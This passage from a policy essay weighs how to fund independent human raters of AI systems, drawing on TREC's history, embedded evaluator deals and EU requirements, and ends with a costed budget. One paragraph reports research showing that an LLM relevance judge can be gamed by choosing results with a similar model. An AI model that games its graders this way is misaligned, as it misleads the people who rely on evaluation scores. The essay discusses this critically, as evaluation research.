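The best precedent for public funding is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992. NIST gives every participating team the same documents and queries. Each team runs its search system and returns a ranked list of documents for each query. NIST then pays assessors, many of them retired intelligence analysts in the early years, to decide which documents are relevant. NIST scores the systems, the teams meet to compare methods, and NIST publishes the judgements for anyone to reuse.

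At 30 seconds per document, judging a collection of 500,000 documents would take over 4,000 hours for a single query. NIST therefore uses a method called pooling. It merges the top documents from each team's list, often the first 100, into a pool, removes the duplicates, and counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant. If 40 teams' lists produce a pool of 1,500 different documents, an assessor can judge them all in twelve and a half hours.

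That shortcut could be unfair to a later system that finds good documents no earlier team found. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Justin Zobel tested for this by removing the documents that only one team had contributed and scoring that team again. The scores usually changed little, but he also concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents.

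TREC's assessors disagreed a great deal, as physicians and psychiatrists do when they rate AI systems. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Ellen Voorhees of NIST had two more assessors judge documents for 49 queries. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors called relevant, both called an average of between 42% and 49% relevant. But the systems' ranking stayed almost the same whichever assessor's judgements she used, so one assessor per query was enough to compare systems.

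Universities and companies can enter TREC on the same terms, and entrants must agree not to base advertising claims on their results. NIST commissioned a study from the research institute RTI International, which estimated in 2010 that every dollar invested in TREC had produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers. The estimate relies partly on what researchers said the programme was worth to them, so it could easily be too high, but even half the benefit would have covered the cost.

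Expert judgements are much easier to reuse in search than in most professional work, though. A document stays the same, so one judgement can be used for every system that retrieves it. If the task is to write a tax memo, each new model produces a new memo that an accountant or an AI judge has to read.

TREC has tried AI judges as well. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's assessors with an AI judge on 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The assessors and the AI ranked the systems very similarly, though the assessors were stricter. Having people correct the AI's judgements did not bring the rankings noticeably closer to those based on human judgements alone.

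Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that a team can exploit such an AI judge by using a similar model to choose its results. A system built that way ranked much higher with the AI judge than with NIST's assessors. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of NIST makes the more basic objection that no system can score better than the model whose judgements define the right answers. Public money for human raters would still be useful after AI judges took over most of the rating, because people would have to supply the judgements that expose these failures.

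### Objections to public funding

Governments buy slowly compared with how fast AI models improve. On GDPval, the best reported score rose from 47.6% in the 2025 paper to 84.9% in April 2026. An agency that took a year to write a tender, compare bids and sign a contract could end up with tasks that every leading model already handled well. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that agencies tend to avoid risks with taxpayers' money, and that bureaucratic inertia slows them in new fields. An agency can reduce the delay by keeping a standing panel and deciding each month what it should rate, but it would still need permission to change the panel's tasks without a new tender.

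Political pressure is harder to avoid. NIST's assessors mostly decided whether a document was about a given subject, but publicly funded raters of AI systems might have to decide whether an answer about abortion or immigration is fair. A minister who disliked the result could cut the budget or change the panel. Choosing what to test is also political. For example, Singapore's government had specialists vote on which prejudices mattered most in their countries.

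Private and charitable money doesn't remove the problem. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, similarly argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, belong to one network of donors, and that the same people appear at several of them. Shared funders and staff are a good reason to publish who pays and to draw money from more than one kind of source, though they don't prove that any finding is wrong.

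The objection that public money would subsidise rich companies is strong in fields where those companies already pay for ratings. Suppose a government spends $10 million on ratings and developers respond by cancelling $8 million of similar work. The public gets only $2 million of additional ratings, plus whatever it gains from being able to see the rest. The objection is weaker for languages and occupations that developers ignore, because they would have less spending to cancel. A programme could also charge developers for grading new models while letting hospitals, schools and researchers see the results free.

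### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic arranged to pay for its own outside evaluation. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will try to provoke harmful behaviour from the models, assess whether the models act as intended, and test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

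Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what independent evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the money should come from pooled or government sources. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic will pay directly.

Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond the payment. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report could embarrass a supplier on which Accenture's own business partly relies. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Bak-Coleman criticises, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant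 commercial business with the company and accept no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture seems to fail the first condition.

Accenture's size counts in its favour because it would depend little on Anthropic's money. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion over five years, that would be about 0.3% of its income. A small non-profit could depend on a contract worth a tenth as much to survive. Accenture can therefore afford to lose the evaluation work, but it may be less willing to damage its wider relationship with Anthropic.

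Anthropic has since added other evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from the non-profit METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is also involved. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. If there are several evaluators, a compromised report from one is more likely to be challenged.

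OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive promised. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can decide how much to give.

These evaluators work on safety. They may hire biologists or security specialists to judge outputs, but the deals are unlikely to pay for panels of accountants or Kannada speakers. The deals do show that a developer can want independent evaluation and have the money for it, but have no neutral body to pay.

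### Who could pay, and who could choose

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop evaluations: AI companies can do it themselves, a public body can do all the work, a public body can work jointly with contractors, or it can give grants to outside teams. The researchers first ask who has the expertise, money, model access and secret information the work requires. They then pick the most suitable of those candidates, considering speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the evaluation didn't work.

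Most of the paper's examples are about dangerous capabilities. It recommends a public body for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, a test that may require classified information. It favors grants to several outside teams for tests of biological risk that use no classified information, possibly along with a requirement that AI companies develop some tests too.

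The same questions give a fairly clear answer for ordinary professional work. Rating a court clerk's paperwork requires no secrets and no special access to the model. It does require people who know the job, and few agencies employ experts in a hundred occupations. Contracts or grants therefore suit it better than a permanent public staff would. Levies, pooled funds and language programmes widen the choice:

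| Model | Main advantage | Main weakness | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public employees | Independence from developers, and access to secret material | Expensive, and too few professions on staff | Government AI safety institutes employ evaluators |
| Contracts | A wide choice of experts, with an agency supervising | Coordination and slow tenders | Agencies already buy specialist work this way |
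| Grants | Room for experiments and for several teams to repeat a test | Less control over quality | Public bodies and charities fund individual projects |
| Levy on developers | Developers pay whether or not they like the results | It needs a law and a fair way to set each share | A proposal |
| Pooled fund | No developer picks or pays its own evaluator | Companies can leave if it is voluntary | An industry AI Safety Fund exists; a fund for assessments is a proposal |
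| State language programmes | Attention to languages with few commercial buyers | The state decides which languages and standards count | Some governments run them |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The companies considered spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute between $9.5 million and $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. A non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel.

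They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. With a pooled fund, a developer would not pay its assessor directly for the assessment, but the assessor could still sell that developer other services. To prevent this, the fund would need a rule like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

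Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions, because a developer that rents its computers might owe very little. The company that owns the data centre records most of the capital spending. Contributions based on the cost of all computing used, rented or owned, would be fairer but harder to check. The plan also relies on companies joining voluntarily. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but it would turn the contributions into public money, which brings delays and political risks.

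Thurnherr and colleagues would prefer governments to help a private market grow over two to four years and then mainly supervise it. They worry that an agency facing budget cuts could become a single point of failure. A market could plausibly take over in law or finance, where clients pay for accurate advice. This is much less likely for the Oshiwambo language, where there may never be enough paying customers to cover the cost of a rating panel.

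Some governments already pay for language work. India's Bhashini programme, for example, collects translations and speech in the country's 22 officially recognised languages. Such programmes exist mainly to build AI systems, but the speakers and linguists they have found could also rate systems, as long as they didn't rate their own work. Where governments have little money, aid agencies and charities could pay the raters. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* says that evaluation in poorly served languages needs far more investment than it currently gets, citing support from the Gates Foundation and Google.org for Masakhane, a group that works on African languages. It also recommends that funders pay for shared standards and free software, so that each project doesn't need to invent its own tests.

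Charities can fill other gaps. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out a plan by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, to ask leading models the same questions every day, mark the answers for qualities such as accuracy and balance, and publish the full results. A government would have difficulty doing this credibly, since some of the questions would concern its own record.

### Europe's requirements for evaluators

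The European Union's AI Act creates demand for outside evaluators but no fund to pay them. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks to society, and an accompanying code of practice sets out when outside evaluators should take part.

The EU's AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a summary in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as finding evaluators who know the field, are skilled in testing and are free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The Office says the report reflects its current view,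 which may change.

A strict financial score would favour evaluators with several clients or public money. If few evaluators have either, the Office will have to accept some that depend on developers for money or delay assessments. A pooled fund would make that choice easier.

Under a regulation, the EU should appoint the AI Act's scientific panel using objective criteria after a public call for candidates. A public rating programme could recruit experts in the same way. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest accreditation, where a public body endorses evaluators who meet its standards without barring the others. That would let someone like Küpers, whose small Oshiwambo project could hardly manage a long application, work without accreditation.

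### Terms that public money could carry

A funder can attach conditions that a rater or a small evaluator couldn't demand from a developer. The first should be equal access. All developers would see the public items on the same day and get the same number of attempts on the private ones. A developer that helped pay would get nothing extra, which would prevent a repeat of FrontierMath, where OpenAI owned problems that its competitors couldn't see. A public body could also negotiate access to models for evaluators, as Thurnherr and colleagues propose, so that a small team doesn't have to bargain with each developer alone.

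The programme should publish its instructions to raters, how it recruited them, and every individual rating with the names removed. Outsiders could then measure how much the raters disagreed. Publication also gives some protection against political pressure, because a minister who wanted a different result would have to change the ratings in public.

Some items would still have to stay secret for a time. Each year, the programme could release a third of the items, along with the experts' reasons, and replace them with the same number of new ones. The contract should provide for an independent audit of the secret items and forbid both funders and developers from reading them before their release.

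To pay raters fairly, the programme would offer a good hourly rate, pay for training, qualifying tests and time spent reading instructions, and tell people roughly how many hours to expect. If it hires through an intermediary, the contract could set a minimum share of the money that must reach the raters. Without such a clause, a government could easily pay $100 an hour while the raters receive $40.

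Raters and evaluators would declare any shares, jobs, grants and other business with developers, and would not do work in which they have a direct interest. Banning everyone with any connection would probably exclude too many good people, especially in small fields. An accountant who once took a $500 consulting job from a developer could still rate tax memos if readers of the results can see that she took it. No one's pay should depend on how well a model does.

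### An illustrative budget

A programme with five experts in each of 100 fields, each working 200 hours a year at $100 an hour, would cost

5 × 100 × 200 × $100 = $10 million a year

before management. Each expert would work about four hours a week and earn $20,000 a year. If management, software and checks added 40%, the total would be $14 million. For comparison, the money that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest averages at least $400 million a year, and Mercor reportedly pays its contractors $10 million in five days or less.

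Each field would get 1,000 hours. The programme could divide them as follows, assuming that a task takes seven hours to prepare and two to review, and that comparing a model's work with a professional's takes one hour:

| Work in one field | Hours in the first year | Hours in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Training and a pilot round | 40 | 40 |
| Preparing tasks | 420 (60 tasks) | 140 (20 replacements) |
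| Reviewing tasks | 120 | 40 |
| Grading, one comparison per task | 420 (7 models) | 780 (13 models) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 60 comparisons per model, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A model that won half of its comparisons in one field might have a true win rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. That is precise enough to warn a court that a model does clerks' work badly, but not to choose between two good models. Averaged over all 100 fields, the standard error falls to about 0.65 points. The programme would give a precise overall ranking, which developers might value most, but only rough results for each field, which most clients care about more. If clients matter more, the government could spend the same money on 25 fields, with 240 tasks in each, and halve the standard error for each field.

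The flat rate of $100 an hour is a simplification, since it is below what several platforms advertise for doctors and probably above what many language specialists earn. Questions about a community's reactions would also need a separate, larger sample of its members, though each member would be needed for less time.

Someone would also have to choose which fields to cover. Extending the programme to all 715 occupations that Mercor's map doesn't cover would cost $71.5 million a year before management costs, and many of those jobs involve physical work that a language model can't do. It would make sense to rank fields by how many people already rely on AI in them, how much harm a bad answer could do, and how little developers spend there. A government that doubts the benefits could start with ten fields for $1 million a year, then see whether hospitals, courts and schools use the results before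 paying for more.
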